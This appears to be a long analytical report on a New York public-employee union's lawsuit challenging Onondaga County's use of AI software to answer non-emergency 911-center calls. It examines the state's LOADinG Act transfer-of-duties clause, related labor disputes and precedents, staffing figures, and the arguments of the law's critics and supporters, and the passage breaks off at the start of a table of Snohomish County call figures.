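CSEA supported the legislation its lawsuit relies on. In its report to members on the 2025 legislative session, CSEA called the LOADinG Act the previous year's "legislative success" and said the new bill, S.7599 in the Senate and A.8295 in the Assembly, built on it. The union said the bill would extend the act's protections to local governments, school districts and the State University of New York. The transfer clause, however, did not apply to counties until the later amendment.

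The report also describes the bill as protecting employees from "layoffs, terminations, or reductions in hours/salary due to AI" and leaves out the transfer of duties. The county could cite this against the union as a sign that even the bill's supporters thought it was about lost jobs and pay. That argument is not very strong, because the description comes from a one-paragraph summary for members, and the statute itself bans transferring duties.

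CSEA's later flyer on the law, which carries the banner "Legislative victory", is closer to the claim in the lawsuit. It lists both displacement and the transfer of existing duties as prohibited effects of using AI, but its opening sentence mentions only "displacement due to Artificial Intelligence".

In the same session, the legislature also passed a bill CSEA supported on layoff rules in union contracts. According to CSEA, the state's Department of Civil Service had interpreted a 2023 law as capping the layoff rights a contract could give employees, which made stronger contracts unenforceable. The bill allowed those contracts to remain in effect. The other subdivision 10 in section 80 probably comes from this bill.

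### The Nassau County charge

When CSEA challenged the software at the Nassau County District Attorney's office in September 2025, the transfer clause did not yet cover counties. The union relied on its contract and on bargaining law instead. Its Local 830 filed an "improper practice charge" with PERB. Such a charge is a formal complaint that a public employer or a union has violated the Taylor Law.

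The dispute was about clerical work. The union said in the charge that for ten years its members had uploaded police records, court dispositions and material showing that prosecutors had met their duty to share evidence with the defense. They usually did this at night, often for overtime pay. According to Newsday, the union complained that "a robotic process" was now doing the work. The software came from SVAM, a technology company in Great Neck, Long Island.

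The office had a growing amount of such work because a 2019 change in state law required prosecutors to share evidence much earlier, which increased the volume of documents it collected. This may explain why the office wanted software, although it has not given its reasons. It paid SVAM more than $440,000 between August 2023 and June 2024.

Those payments began about two years before the union filed its charge. Local 830's president, Kris Kalender, was part of a new leadership that took over in July 2025. He said he had tried several times since the summer to reach District Attorney Anne Donnelly about the labor agreement, and that she had not responded. The date the software took over the members' work is unknown.

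The union accused the office of changing its members' duties without negotiating. It wanted the office to stop using the system and pay members their lost wages. In its charge, the union conceded that the contract did not expressly prohibit the software. But Kalender told the Long Island Press that the contract has a subcontracting clause that reserves the union's work for its members. The clause dates from around 2021, he said, before AI was a consideration.

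Whether that clause covers software is debatable. The county pays an outside company whose product does what employees used to do, so the effect on them is much the same as if SVAM had sent its own clerks. Kalender said the union had found the county's contracts with the company, which described the product as "a bot to do the work that we do". But an office that buys software and runs it itself, as it would a scanner, has not necessarily hired a subcontractor.

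Local 830 treated automation as another kind of outsourcing. On October 14, 2025, it held a "Rally Against the Bot" near the district attorney's office in Mineola. In a Facebook post before the rally, it told members that "whether it's through automation or subcontracting, the message is the same". Kalender said the union was not against technology and called AI potentially "a useful tool". He objected to the office introducing it without negotiations and using it to replace people who were doing the work.

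The county's side is not public. Donnelly's office declined to comment and referred Newsday to a county spokesman, who did not respond. The outcome of the charge is also unknown.

Even a victory in Nassau might give CSEA less than it seeks in Onondaga. An employer that has failed to bargain may have to reverse a change and pay lost wages, but it can then negotiate to use the same software. Kalender described negotiation as one of the union's aims. The transfer clause, however, bans the transfer of duties outright, so CSEA can ask a court to stop the county from using the tool and does not have to argue that the county failed to negotiate.

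SVAM's product might also be harder to challenge under the newer law. Besides AI, the company sells "robotic process automation," software that repeats steps a clerk would take, such as copying information from one program to another, often by following fixed rules. Section 80(10) excludes basic automation, so CSEA would have to show that the Nassau system goes beyond it. A tool that holds a conversation is a much clearer example of AI.

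### The dispute in Hamilton County, Ohio

The closest known parallel to the Onondaga case is in Hamilton County, Ohio, where the union representing the county's communications officers objected to software for non-emergency calls before the county had begun using it. In June 2026, the union sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding an end to plans for "unilateral implementation of this AI software", arguing that the software altered the terms of its contract. The union gave the county until July 7 to abandon the plan and agree to bargain.

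Hamilton County put the plan on hold, the local television station WCPO reported in *Hamilton County Emergency Communications Center's proposed AI system on hold*. As the station described it, the union based its demand on the contract and the county's obligation to bargain, and did not mention any law on AI.

The proposed software came from Aurelian, which sells call-answering systems to emergency centers. Max Keenan, its chief executive, told WCPO that the system would collect details of problems such as noise complaints for the officers who respond, direct other callers to the right department, and transfer emergencies to a person. He said it would answer only the county's separate non-emergency line. "If you call 911 you get a human," he said. But under the arrangement Onondaga County described, call-takers can also transfer people who dialed 911 to the software.

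Andy Knapp, the director of the Hamilton County center, declined to discuss the talks with the union but defended the idea of using AI. He said that any AI the county adopted would handle only non-emergency calls and would free trained staff for emergencies. He added that the county had a responsibility to carefully explore any technology that could safely speed up emergency response.

Keenan made the same argument more bluntly, comparing emergency call-takers who handle routine calls to Navy SEALs working as mall cops. He also said that more than 50 agencies used Aurelian's system and that it had "not taken a single job in the US". That claim comes from the vendor, which might not know whether a customer had left a post empty because of the software. It also does not address the Ohio union's reported complaint that the county was changing the contract's terms without bargaining.

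The pause in Ohio is limited evidence for the union's legal position, because a county may pause a plan to avoid a dispute without accepting that the union is right. Hamilton County also had less to undo because it had not yet connected the software, which WCPO had been told was not ready to show to reporters. Onondaga County's tool already answers calls, so the county would have to find people to take those calls if it paused the tool. It is unknown whether Hamilton County has since reached an agreement with the union or revived the plan.

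## The county's case and the case against the law

Onondaga County's response to the lawsuit is unknown. Before the suit, officials often said they wanted the answering tool because routine calls were keeping overstretched call-takers from emergencies, and that software could take the routine calls instead. Two think tanks that criticize the LOADinG Act go further, arguing that a ban on transferring duties blocks most of what governments could gain from AI, even when no employee would lose work.

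### The county's reasons

Call-takers gave the ten-digit lines the same priority as 911, so a complaint about a parked car could keep a call-taker busy when someone else called to report a heart attack. In June 2025, officials told legislators that giving such calls to the AI tool would help the center answer faster, according to the Onondaga County Legislature's minutes.

Officials also presented the AI products as relief for staff. Julie Corn, the center's commissioner, told legislators in October 2025 that spending 85% or more of one's working time on calls eventually causes burnout. She said that the time staff spend on calls matters as much as how serious the calls are. If she is right, removing routine calls would help even though they are less distressing than emergencies. The center was also trying other remedies, including a quiet room and a therapy dog.

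The obvious alternative to software is hiring, which is slow and expensive. Each recruit trains beside an experienced employee, so for months the center pays two people to do one person's work. The staffing analysis called for 17 additional employees, who would cost roughly $2 million a year based on the center's average spending on pay and benefits per staff member in 2024. The county is paying $350,000 in 2026 for all of Prepared's products. The comparison is rough, because the average includes overtime and part-time staff, and the software can do only part of an employee's job.

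Other centers nearby face similar problems. The 911 center in Cayuga County, Onondaga's western neighbor, was scheduling 16-hour double shifts in October 2026, according to *Cayuga County 911 dispatchers face double shifts as another employee resigns* (2026), a report on the news site Fingerlakes1.com. Its staff logged 311 hours of overtime in the first two weeks of that month. When Oneida County introduced its Prepared systems, county executive Anthony Picente said the systems would help dispatchers "remain focused on the calls that require immediate attention", much the same reason Onondaga's officials gave.

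The strain on staff was not Onondaga's only motive. Corn told legislators in October 2025 that the AI program fit an initiative of the county executive, Ryan McMahon. At the June meeting where officials announced that they had chosen Prepared, they also said the center would soon have no vacancies.

### The staffing shortage

In June 2025, officials expected a class of eight recruits that fall to fill every funded position. But in 2026, Corn and county spokesman Justin Sayles told Central Current that the center had a significant staffing shortage.

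The two statements probably use different measures of full staffing, so the center could have gone from nearly full to seriously short without losing anyone. In June officials were counting the positions the county had agreed to pay for. By October Corn had the results of the staffing analysis, the first in more than five years, which estimated how many people the center needed for the county's population and call volume. She told the committee that the 2026 budget had no money for additional positions, according to the Onondaga County Legislature's minutes.

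Employees may also have left in 2026, but no vacancy or turnover figures for that year are known. The committee asked for a copy of the staffing analysis, but the analysis is not known to be public. The minutes attribute the analysis's method to the "Armed Forces Career Office", almost certainly a mistake for APCO, the professional association that certifies the center's training program.

Older figures show that the center had trouble keeping staff. The Onondaga County Department of Emergency Communications blamed the shortage on a hiring freeze during the COVID-19 pandemic in its *2023 Annual Report* (2024). The center hired heavily afterward but kept losing people. Of the 27 employees who left in 2024, 18 resigned, six retired and the county dismissed three, according to the department's *Annual Report* for that year. Those departures equaled more than a fifth of the center's full-time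 staff. Eight of the 26 people hired that year had left by year's end, six of them because they failed their training.

Overtime is harder to judge because the county has not published a separate figure for it. The center spent $12.2 million on personnel in 2024, 18% more than its budget of $10.4 million, and overtime probably accounts for some of the excess. Corn expected personnel spending to exceed the budget again in 2025.

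Officials have given two explanations for the overtime. In June 2025 they said training made it look high, because a trainee and a trainer were both on the floor. That fits the department's records, in which annual training hours rose from about 7,500 in 2020 to 27,900 in 2024. In October Corn said the center did not have enough staff to do the job, and that this was why people called in sick and others worked overtime. Both explanations may be true. Overtime caused by training should fall once the recruits qualify, with or without the AI answering tool, but any caused by having too few posts will continue until the county adds staff or reduces their work.

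### How quickly the center answers

Officials told legislators in June 2025 that the answering tool would "help 90/10s". The 90/10 target is to answer 90% of calls within ten seconds. In 2020 the National Emergency Number Association, a professional body for 911 centers, adopted a looser national standard of 90% within 15 seconds and 95% within 20. Onondaga's table of answering times still includes the ten-second target and the 95% target for 20 seconds.

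| Time to answer | Share of calls in 2024 | County target | National standard (2020) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Within 10 seconds | 87.4% | 90% | None |
| Within 15 seconds | 92.0% | None | 90% |
| Within 20 seconds | 94.7% | 95% | 95% |

The center missed its ten-second target in every month of 2024. It met the national 15-second standard and narrowly missed the 20-second one.

These results are worse than the 91% of calls answered within ten seconds that the department lists among its accomplishments in the same annual report. The 91% is probably left over from the year before, since the 2023 report contains the same sentence with the same number. It may instead cover only emergency calls. The table covers 450,505 calls, more than the number of 911 calls staff answered, so it must include some calls on other lines.

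The department also published a ten-year chart of the 90/10 measure, but its year labels seem to be one year early, because it shows the 2024 result under 2023. With the labels corrected, the share of calls answered within ten seconds fell from 95.6% in 2020 to 91.7% in 2023 and 87.4% in 2024, the only year of the ten below 90%.

The center did become slower, which is consistent with a staff shortage. It is less clear that non-emergency calls caused the slowdown. Between 2022 and 2024, calls on the ten-digit and information lines fell by about 9%, while staff answered 12% more 911 calls. Some of the additional 911 calls may have been about routine matters.

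The number of calls does not fully explain the delays either. The two slowest months of 2024 were September and October, when the center received about 38,000 calls a month and answered 84.9% of them within ten seconds. In June and July it received more than 42,000 a month and answered a larger share within that time. The difference may come from how many trained people were available, but the department does not publish staffing by month.

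The answering tool could still help, whatever caused the delays. To reach 90% in 2024, staff would have had to answer about 12,000 more calls within ten seconds, or 33 a day. The tool might take far more calls than that from the ten-digit lines. It would help less with routine calls to 911, because a call-taker still has to answer them before transferring them to the software.

Software can answer almost instantly, so if the department counts the tool's calls, the 90/10 figure will rise even if people with emergencies wait as long as before. No answering times for 2025 or 2026 are known.

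### The critics' argument

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York City, and the Empire Center, a fiscally conservative one in Albany, are both critics of public-sector union power. Ken Girardin criticized the act as an Empire Center analyst shortly after Governor Hochul signed it and now works at the Manhattan Institute, so the two groups' views on the law are not entirely independent.

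The Manhattan Institute argues in its September 2026 brief that AI helps governments most when it takes over routine information work, such as processing applications and sorting requests. To benefit, a government must move this work from its employees to software, which the transfer clause forbids. The institute therefore says the law permits AI "everywhere except where it is most valuable".

The institute says the transfer clause also bars governments from introducing software gradually and leaving posts empty as people retire, which would avoid layoffs. It also expects managers to avoid uses of AI that might be legal, because their agency would face the consequences of misreading the law, while the public as a whole would share the benefits of a successful project. The institute sees the same imbalance in the politics of the law, since public employees have a strong reason to defend it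 and each taxpayer has only a weak reason to oppose it.

The law's critics would argue that Onondaga County should be able to give barking-dog complaints to software and keep its trained staff for emergencies. If the county's account is accurate, the center is a good example for them, because it says it needs more people and has promised that the software will not replace anyone.

The institute's evidence for the benefits of AI is less direct. It cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose productivity rose by 14% on average when they used an AI assistant. It also cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals spent on routine writing by about 40%, and a British trial in which 20,000 civil servants reported saving 26 minutes a day. In all three, people kept their duties and used AI to do them faster. The studies show that AI can save time, but not that a government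 has to transfer duties to AI to get that benefit. Onondaga's transcription product is much more like these assistants than its answering tool is.

The institute also cites more relevant work from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, where researchers estimated that 84% of the central government's complex but repetitive transactions were highly automatable, and that saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work annually. These figures are estimates of what software could do, not measurements of what happened when a government used it.

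The Empire Center bases its argument on earlier automation in New York. The state employed about 43,400 office and clerical workers in 1988 and about 14,700 in 2023, a fall of two-thirds, as technology took over tasks such as typing and filing. Three public authorities also replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automated systems, which the center says reduced pollution and travel times as well as costs. These examples are reasonable evidence that a government can automate a great deal of work and serve the public better. They also support the unions' concern, because the work disappeared and, as the center acknowledges, the toll systems displaced workers.

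The Empire Center wrote in December 2024 about the original act, which was broader than the current law. Much of the clerical decline probably came from word processors and other ordinary office software, which current section 80(10) does not restrict.

Neither group has shown that the law has slowed the use of AI. The Manhattan Institute says it is too early for firm conclusions about the law's effects. Oneida and Onondaga counties both began using software to answer calls when the transfer clause already covered them, so the clause evidently did not deter either county. A court order against Onondaga's tool would give the critics their first clear example of the law stopping a project.

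### The supporters' reply

Neither of the act's sponsors, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis, is known to have answered the critics directly. Supporters have mostly defended the law by arguing that governments should be careful with AI and that its use should not harm employees.

When Hochul approved the original act, she wrote that the state must use technology "thoughtfully and responsibly" and that workers should have a chance to help shape the changes and benefit from them. Wayne Spence, president of the Public Employees Federation, a large union of state workers, called the law "a rational and thoughtful approach to managing the state workforce". Mario Cilento, who leads the New York State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, praised its transparency rules and its "commonsense protections" for employees.

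The argument from caution has weakened since then, because the legislature repealed the act's requirements for human review and impact assessments. The transfer clause remains, and it would forbid giving employees' duties to a tool even if the tool made fewer mistakes than they did.

The argument about jobs is stronger. An official's promise that software will not replace anyone does not bind whoever runs the county in five years, and a ban on transferring duties guards against a later decision to leave posts empty. But the ban also covers cases in which no employee would have been harmed. The supporters' published statements include no figures on how many public employees have lost work to AI or were likely to, so it is hard to say how much harm the ban prevents.

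The ban also goes further than Hochul's wish for workers to help shape the use of AI. The legislature could have required employers to negotiate with unions before introducing such software, which is closer to what DC 37 wants in Rodriguez's article. Under the transfer clause, consulting staff gives an employer no additional right to move their duties. However, a union that can block a project is in a strong position to negotiate, and some supporters may value the clause for that reason.

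The law's critics exaggerate how much it forbids. The Manhattan Institute says that it prevents "almost any productivity improvements through the use of AI", but the transfer clause protects only work that employees currently do, and governments leave some work undone. In Suffolk County, on Long Island, a pilot program uses AI to answer calls to the consumer affairs office. According to Newsday, it cut calls that went to voicemail or other automated responses by about half, and the software resolved about 200 calls a week by itself. If nobody was answering those calls before, the county may have improved its service without transferring anyone's duties. County legislators still warned against letting the technology eventually replace employees.

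## Whether the law forbids the tool, and who can enforce it

Section 80(10) probably forbids the answering tool, at least on lines where the software speaks to callers before any employee does. The county's best hope is to persuade a court that the transfer clause protects jobs, not individual tasks, or that CSEA had no right to sue. Neither side has published its legal arguments, so most of the arguments below are based on analysis of the statute and earlier labor cases.

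### Whether the tool is an AI system

The transfer clause covers only work that goes to an "artificial intelligence system", and the answering tool almost certainly fits the definition. The New York State Senate's text lists natural language processing, which lets software handle ordinary speech and writing, and the tool needs it to talk with callers. The tool also decides whether to continue each conversation or transfer the caller to a person.

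The county could rely on the exclusion for rule-based automation, because a list of emergency words works like a fixed rule. Anthony Picente, the Oneida County executive, told WRVO (2026) that his office had tested its own Prepared system with words such as "fire" and "gun", and that these words ended the conversation. Onondaga's tool may work the same way. But the exclusion probably does not apply, because the keyword rule is only one part of a tool that otherwise converses freely.

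The county could also argue that routine calls have too little to do with public safety to meet the definition. That argument would be awkward because officials justified the tool by predicting that it would free call-takers for emergencies and help the center answer faster. If they were right, the tool affects emergency services even when it handles only routine calls.

### Whether employees were doing the work

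The transfer clause protects duties that employees "currently" perform, but the legislature did not specify what date "currently" refers to. It could be December 19, 2025, when the clause began to cover county employees, or the day in 2026 when the tool took its first call.

Employees were apparently answering non-emergency calls on both dates. The center had staff on its information line in June 2025, according to the Onondaga County Legislature's minutes, and still had an employee dedicated to non-emergency calls in April 2026. The county might propose a later date, such as the day CSEA sued, when software was already taking some calls. A court is unlikely to accept that date, because an employer could then escape the law by moving the work before anyone had time to object.

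The clause also requires the duties to be "existing", but the word probably adds little. Chapter 86, the New York State Senate's *S. 8831*, repeats the clause for several kinds of school and college. The versions for the State University and the City University of New York leave out "existing", while the version for community colleges includes it. There is no obvious reason to give community college staff less protection.

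A harder question would arise if the center received, say, 10,000 more non-emergency calls a year than it did before the tool was introduced. The county could argue that the extra calls are new work, citing the legislature's repeal of the ban on transferring future duties. CSEA could respond that answering non-emergency calls is a single duty, however many people call. The argument is of little use to the county now, because calls to its ten-digit and information lines were falling before it introduced the tool.

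### Whether a partial transfer counts

Employees presumably still answer some non-emergency calls, including those the tool hands back, so the county could argue that it has not transferred the duty. The displacement clause expressly covers "partial displacement", but the transfer clause has no equivalent phrase, which might mean the legislature wanted to ban only complete transfers.

This argument leads to the strange result that an employer could give software 99% of the calls and comply with the law by leaving one employee to answer the rest. A court would more likely ask whether an identifiable part of the employees' work has moved to the software.

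The answer may depend on how the court describes the duty. The county would prefer a broad description, such as answering the center's telephones, because its staff still do that, while CSEA would prefer a narrower one, such as answering the information line. The center treated the information line as separate work, with its own call-takers and call count, which supports CSEA. The ten-digit lines are less clearly separate, since the employees who answered them also answered 911.

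### Whether the clause protects tasks or only jobs

The largest legal question is whether an employer breaks the law by moving work to software when no employee loses a job, hours or pay. A broad reading would forbid this because the legislature joined the clauses on displacing employees and transferring work with "or", so a transfer alone is enough. A narrow reading would allow it because the whole subdivision exists to protect employees from losing their positions.

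The main argument for the narrow reading is that the legislature put the clause in section 80, where the heading and most of the text concern layoffs. CSEA's 2025 summary for members adds a little support.

The county could make a subtler argument from the older wording of section 80. The first subdivision, in the New York State Senate's text, already uses the phrase "transfer of functions" to mean that one government takes over an operation from another and receives the employees who run it. It also lists "abolition of functions" among the reasons an employer might eliminate positions. If "functions" has a similar meaning in subdivision 10, the transfer clause might forbid giving software a whole operation, such as running the 911 center, but not a share of its phone calls.

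The word "duties" weakens this argument. The legislature barred the transfer of "duties and functions", and an employee's duties are ordinarily individual tasks. The narrow reading also leaves the transfer clause with almost no purpose, because the displacement clause already covers lost positions, reduced regular hours and lower wages. Courts usually avoid interpretations that make part of a statute redundant. New York courts may use a section's heading to resolve an ambiguity, but not to override clear words.

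The legislature has also put the clause in sections unrelated to layoffs. Public.Law's *N.Y. Education Law Section 115* reproduces one such section, which covers only how public universities and community colleges use AI and automated tools. The legislature added that section in December 2025 and replaced it two months later with separate provisions for each kind of institution. However, some other copies of the clause are in sections about abolished teaching positions, so the evidence from placement is mixed.

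Overall, the broad reading is more natural. The Manhattan Institute also reads the law broadly, but it opposes the law and so has an interest in making it look severe.

### Three ways to use the software

On the narrow reading, a county may use AI in any of the following ways as long as no employee loses a position, regular hours, pay or benefits. On the broad reading, whether a use is allowed depends on what the software does and what employees did before.

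#### Software that transcribes for a call-taker

A transcription product is probably legal because it gives employees another record without taking over a duty. Central Current reports that Onondaga's call-takers still take their own notes.

Using software to translate calls would probably be legal too, because the transfer clause protects only work that public employees perform, and the county's live interpreters work for an outside company. It might not be legal if bilingual call-takers also translated calls as part of their jobs.

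Section 80(10) briefly covered "automated decision-making tools," which included software that supports human decisions, according to the New York State Senate's text of chapter 711. The legislature has since removed these tools from the section, so employers can argue that it no longer covers software that only supports an employee's decision, unless the software also meets the separate definition of an AI system.

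The county's quality-checking product carries more legal risk than transcription. In June 2025 a staff member was regularly reviewing colleagues' calls. If software now does those reviews instead, the county may have transferred a duty, even though the software never speaks to a caller. If the employee still does the reviews and uses the software to find calls worth checking, the county has a good defense. CSEA's suit reportedly does not concern this product.

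#### Software that answers only when no person is free

Whether this kind of software takes over employees' work depends mainly on what used to happen to the calls. If they went to voicemail, as some did in Suffolk County, and employees never dealt with them afterward, the employer has moved little or none of its employees' work to the software.

At the Onondaga center, by contrast, callers waited on hold until an information call-taker was free. Software that picked up after a short wait would take some calls that an employee would have answered a few minutes later. The county would have a stronger defense for calls in which the caller would have hung up before an employee answered.

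A court could compare how many non-emergency calls employees answered before and after the county began using the software. If the number stayed about the same, the software probably added to the service without taking their work. An employer could abuse such a rule by leaving posts vacant, because all the remaining employees would be busy more often and more calls would go to the software.

#### Software that answers first

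Software that answers calls first is the clearest violation on the broad reading of the law. Under Onondaga's plan for the ten-digit lines, the software talks to callers and sorts their calls, work that employees used to do.

Picente was praising the Oneida system when he told WRVO that instead of a 911 operator having to handle a routine call, "this AI system just deals with it". His statement would be useful evidence for a union there because it comes close to describing the transfer of a duty from operators to the AI.

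When someone dials 911 in Onondaga, the call-taker is still responsible for sorting the call. But the callers who now go to the software would previously have gone to an information call-taker.

### Whether CSEA can sue

Section 80(10) does not expressly give unions or employees a right to sue, but New York courts sometimes infer one. They ask whether the plaintiff belongs to the group the legislature wanted to benefit, whether lawsuits would promote the statute's purpose, and whether they would be consistent with the rest of the legislature's scheme. Public employees clearly belong to the group section 80(10) benefits. The county's best response would be that the legislature expected unions to go to PERB, the existing agency for labor disputes.

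CSEA may not need an inferred right to sue. In New York, someone harmed by a public body's unlawful action can ask a court to annul it through an Article 78 proceeding, and a union can usually bring such a case for its members. The deadline is generally four months after the decision becomes final. CSEA probably met it if the period began when the tool took its first call, because the county still described the tool as upcoming in early June. It is unclear from the published reports whether CSEA used this procedure.

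The county could also argue that only PERB may hear the dispute. The Taylor Law gives PERB exclusive authority over improper practices, including an employer's failure to negotiate changes it must bargain over. If a court decided that CSEA was really complaining about a failure to negotiate, it would probably dismiss the suit.

The allegation that Police1 summarizes differs because it concerns a state ban on moving the work at all. Section 80 is also in a separate part of the Civil Service Law (article 5) from the Taylor Law (article 14). PERB might have to interpret section 80(10) when deciding what an employer must negotiate, but no provision puts the agency in charge of enforcing it. The Manhattan Institute nevertheless expects most challenges under the law to go to PERB. No PERB or court ruling under section 80(10) had come to light by early December 2026.

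### What PERB would ask

PERB would start from its 1985 decision about the Niagara Frontier Transportation Authority, which runs public transit around Buffalo. Under that decision, PERB asks whether only members of the bargaining unit had done the work, and whether the new workers do substantially similar work. If both are true, the employer has broken the Taylor Law by moving the work without negotiating, unless the qualifications for the job have changed significantly. If they have, PERB weighs the employer's interests against the employees'. CSEA's *Union Job Protection 101* (2019), a guide by the union's legal department, explains the test and many of the decisions applying it.

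One of those decisions concerned work much like the answering tool's. Rochester police officers took non-emergency criminal complaints by telephone in a "tele-serve" unit. The city gave this work to civilians without negotiating, and PERB ruled against it in 1994. Interns had sometimes taken the calls too, but PERB did not count this against the union because the interns were essentially trainee officers.

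#### Exclusive work

Onondaga County lost a PERB case in 1994 over sending all its laboratory testing for sexually transmitted diseases to a private company. The company had already done some of the tests, so the county argued that the work did not belong exclusively to its employees. But county employees had performed 54,000 tests in 1992 and the company only 841. PERB treated the company's share as insignificant, according to CSEA, whose Onondaga Local 834 was the union in the case.

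Unions lose when people outside the bargaining unit have regularly done the same work. In *Matter of Sliker v New York State Pub. Empl. Relations Bd* (2007), the Appellate Division, Third Department, a state appeals court in Albany, upheld a PERB decision against school groundskeepers. Their supervisor, who was not in the unit, had mowed lawns, raked leaves and marked out playing fields during his ten years in the job. The school district could therefore hire a contractor for the work without negotiating. If supervisors or administrative staff outside CSEA's unit regularly answered Onondaga's non-emergency calls, the county could make the same argument.

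The center's nurse and mental health programs would probably not help the county much. In *Matter of Board of Educ. of the Newburgh Enlarged City Sch. Dist.* (2025), the same court considered school social workers and psychologists who sometimes referred students to outside agencies, but only for services beyond their own duties, such as psychiatric treatment. The court agreed with PERB that these referrals did not take away the employees' exclusive claim to counseling students in school. Similarly, sending some callers to a nurse does not show that outsiders were answering questions about parking.

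CSEA would not have to prove any of this under the transfer clause, which protects duties that employees perform even if other people perform them too.

#### Similar work and better service

An employer cannot avoid negotiating just by showing that the new arrangement works better. The town of Smithtown hired a private company to collect discarded household appliances and similar metal waste, and argued that the company came more often and worked faster. PERB found in 1992 that the work was unchanged and that better service was not a defense. It has also held that an employer's need to save money does not excuse it from negotiating.

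The county might do better by arguing that the qualifications have changed. The city of Newburgh abolished the jobs of its animal control officers and gave their work to police officers, whose job required different qualifications. According to Public Personnel Law's *Duties of the position assigned to employees in a different negotiating unit* (2011), PERB weighed the two sides' interests and ruled for the city because the city's managerial concerns outweighed "a mere loss of unit work".

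Software has no civil service qualifications. The county could call this the greatest possible change in qualifications and ask PERB to weigh its staff shortage against the loss of some routine calls. If no employee had lost pay or a position, the county might well win. CSEA could answer that the calls are the same as before, and that an employer should not gain an advantage by choosing a replacement that qualifications do not apply to.

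PERB has sometimes allowed employers to move work without bargaining when the change did not harm employees. In 1980 it let the city of Albany give civilians some police work, including communications. Onondaga's assurance that AI would not replace anyone would therefore help the county more at PERB than in a case about the transfer clause.

The union's contract could also matter. PERB has ruled that CSEA gave up its right to negotiate over outsourcing when it agreed to clauses letting management decide who performs the work. It is unknown whether Onondaga's contract has such a clause. The Manhattan Institute says unions cannot bargain away the protections in section 80(10), because the statute sets a minimum that applies regardless of the contract.

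#### New technology

PERB is not known to have decided whether an employer must negotiate before giving employees' work to AI. Its test is about moving work to other workers, and the county could argue that software is a tool managers may choose.

A 2011 federal decision partly supports CSEA. The National Labor Relations Board, which handles private-sector disputes, ruled that a manufacturer called O.G.S. Technologies had to negotiate before outsourcing its die-cutting. The company wanted to use more advanced technology, but the board found that it had changed only a manufacturing method, not the nature of its business. Onondaga's center has likewise changed how it answers calls without changing the service it provides. However, private-sector decisions do not bind PERB, and O.G.S. sent its work to another company's employees rather than to software.

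New York City has its own labor board, the Board of Collective Bargaining, which rejected a similar claim of managerial freedom in *In the Matter of the Improper Practice Proceeding*. The city argued that it had a right to choose the "methods, means, and personnel" of its operations. The board found that the city's transportation department had still broken its duty to bargain by assigning work that belonged exclusively to a marine engineers' union to people outside the unit. The replacements in that case were also human, so it is uncertain how PERB would treat software.

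#### What a PERB case can achieve

New York's Public Employment Relations Board (PERB) can order an employer to return work to the bargaining unit, and a court can enforce the order. In the Newburgh schools case, the district kept county social workers in its schools after the grant for a pilot program ended in 2017, although the teachers' union had withdrawn its consent. PERB ordered the district to return the counseling work, and the Appellate Division, Third Department, upheld and enforced the order in November 2025. The case took years partly because a procedural dispute sent it back to a lower court in 2023.

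A case that took eight years would be of little use under section 80(10), which expires in July 2028. The Taylor Law has no expiry date, so CSEA could benefit from filing a PERB charge as well as the lawsuit. The union generally has only four months after a violation to file a charge, and it is unknown whether it has done so.

### Stopping the tool before a final ruling

CSEA could ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the county from using the tool while the case continues. It is unknown whether the union has done so.

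To get a preliminary injunction in New York, CSEA would have to show that it is likely to win, that its members would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness favors an order. The wording of the transfer clause helps CSEA show that it is likely to win, but the outcome is harder to predict because there is no earlier ruling.

Irreparable harm, meaning harm that money or a later court order could not repair, would be harder to prove. The county could repay any lost wages, and no employee is known to have lost a job or pay because of the tool. CSEA could argue that the loss of protected duties is itself the harm, and that a slow case might take up most of the time left before section 80(10) expires. A judge might still find that returning the calls to employees after a final ruling would be an adequate remedy.

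On fairness, the county could argue that suspending the tool would send more calls to an already short-staffed center. CSEA could reply that the county created the problem by adopting the software after the ban applied. A judge who found both arguments reasonable could limit the order to certain lines or give the county several weeks to arrange staffing. CSEA would normally have to provide security to cover the county's losses if the injunction proved unjustified.

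A union can also seek a temporary order through PERB. Once it has filed a charge, it can ask the agency to go to court for the order or to let the union do so. The union must show reasonable cause to believe that the employer committed an improper practice, and immediate, irreparable harm that would make a later ruling in its favor ineffective. CSEA would have much the same difficulty showing harm there.

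### Possible outcomes

If the court dismissed the case because CSEA cannot sue or must go to PERB, it would leave the meaning of the transfer clause undecided. Other public employers could not safely conclude that their own software was legal, but they would face less risk of a quick court order. Unions might have to rely more on bargaining rules, which take longer to enforce.

The county could also win on the definition of an AI system. If the court held that answering routine calls does not directly affect the public, the decision would help offices that use AI to give opening hours or explain forms. It would matter less to an agency that uses AI to decide who receives benefits, because the definition explicitly mentions such decisions.

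A ruling for the county based on the narrow reading would have a much broader effect. State agencies, local governments and school districts could give individual tasks to AI as long as employees kept their positions, regular hours, pay and benefits. They could probably also leave positions unfilled when employees resigned.

If CSEA won on the broad reading, Oneida County would be the most obvious next target, because it uses the same company's system for the same kind of call. Suffolk County would have a better defense if its software takes only calls that employees were not answering. The ruling would also matter to schools and public universities, because the legislature gave their employees nearly identical protection. Employers could respond by limiting AI to assisting staff or to work that nobody was doing before.

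The court could instead reach a middle position, such as letting the tool take calls only when every employee is busy. That would give other 911 centers a practical rule, but they would need good records of when staff were free and how many calls they answered.

A trial judge's ruling on any of these questions would not bind judges in other cases. An appeal from Onondaga County would normally go to the Appellate Division's Fourth Department, in Rochester. Trial courts across the state would generally have to follow that court's decision until another department or the state's highest court disagreed.

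The two sides could also settle, perhaps by agreeing on minimum staffing or on which lines the software may answer. If the Manhattan Institute is right that unions cannot waive the statute's protections, an employee who disliked the terms might still try to challenge the tool. A settlement would set no precedent, but other unions could use it as a model if they learned about a planned system early enough. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil service law* (2026), a bill Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced in April, would require public employers to give notice when they intend to buy or deploy new AI technology.

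## Whether AI call answering helps or harms the service

Several 911 centers in the United States have used AI to relieve staff of a large share of non-emergency calls. There is much less evidence that this gets people with emergencies a faster answer, and the published results do not include how often the software mistakes an emergency for a routine call. None of the results appears to come from Prepared's answering tool, so they are only indirect evidence of what will happen in Onondaga County.

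### Results that centers have reported

The most detailed figures, given below, come from the *2025 Annual Report* (2026) of SNO911, the 911 center for Snohomish County, north of Seattle. SNO911 began using an AI voice system called Ava in late 2024. Ava is made by Aurelian, the company whose software Hamilton County, Ohio, put on hold.

| Snohomish County | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
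| Emergency calls | 536,482 | 489,604 | 484,642 |
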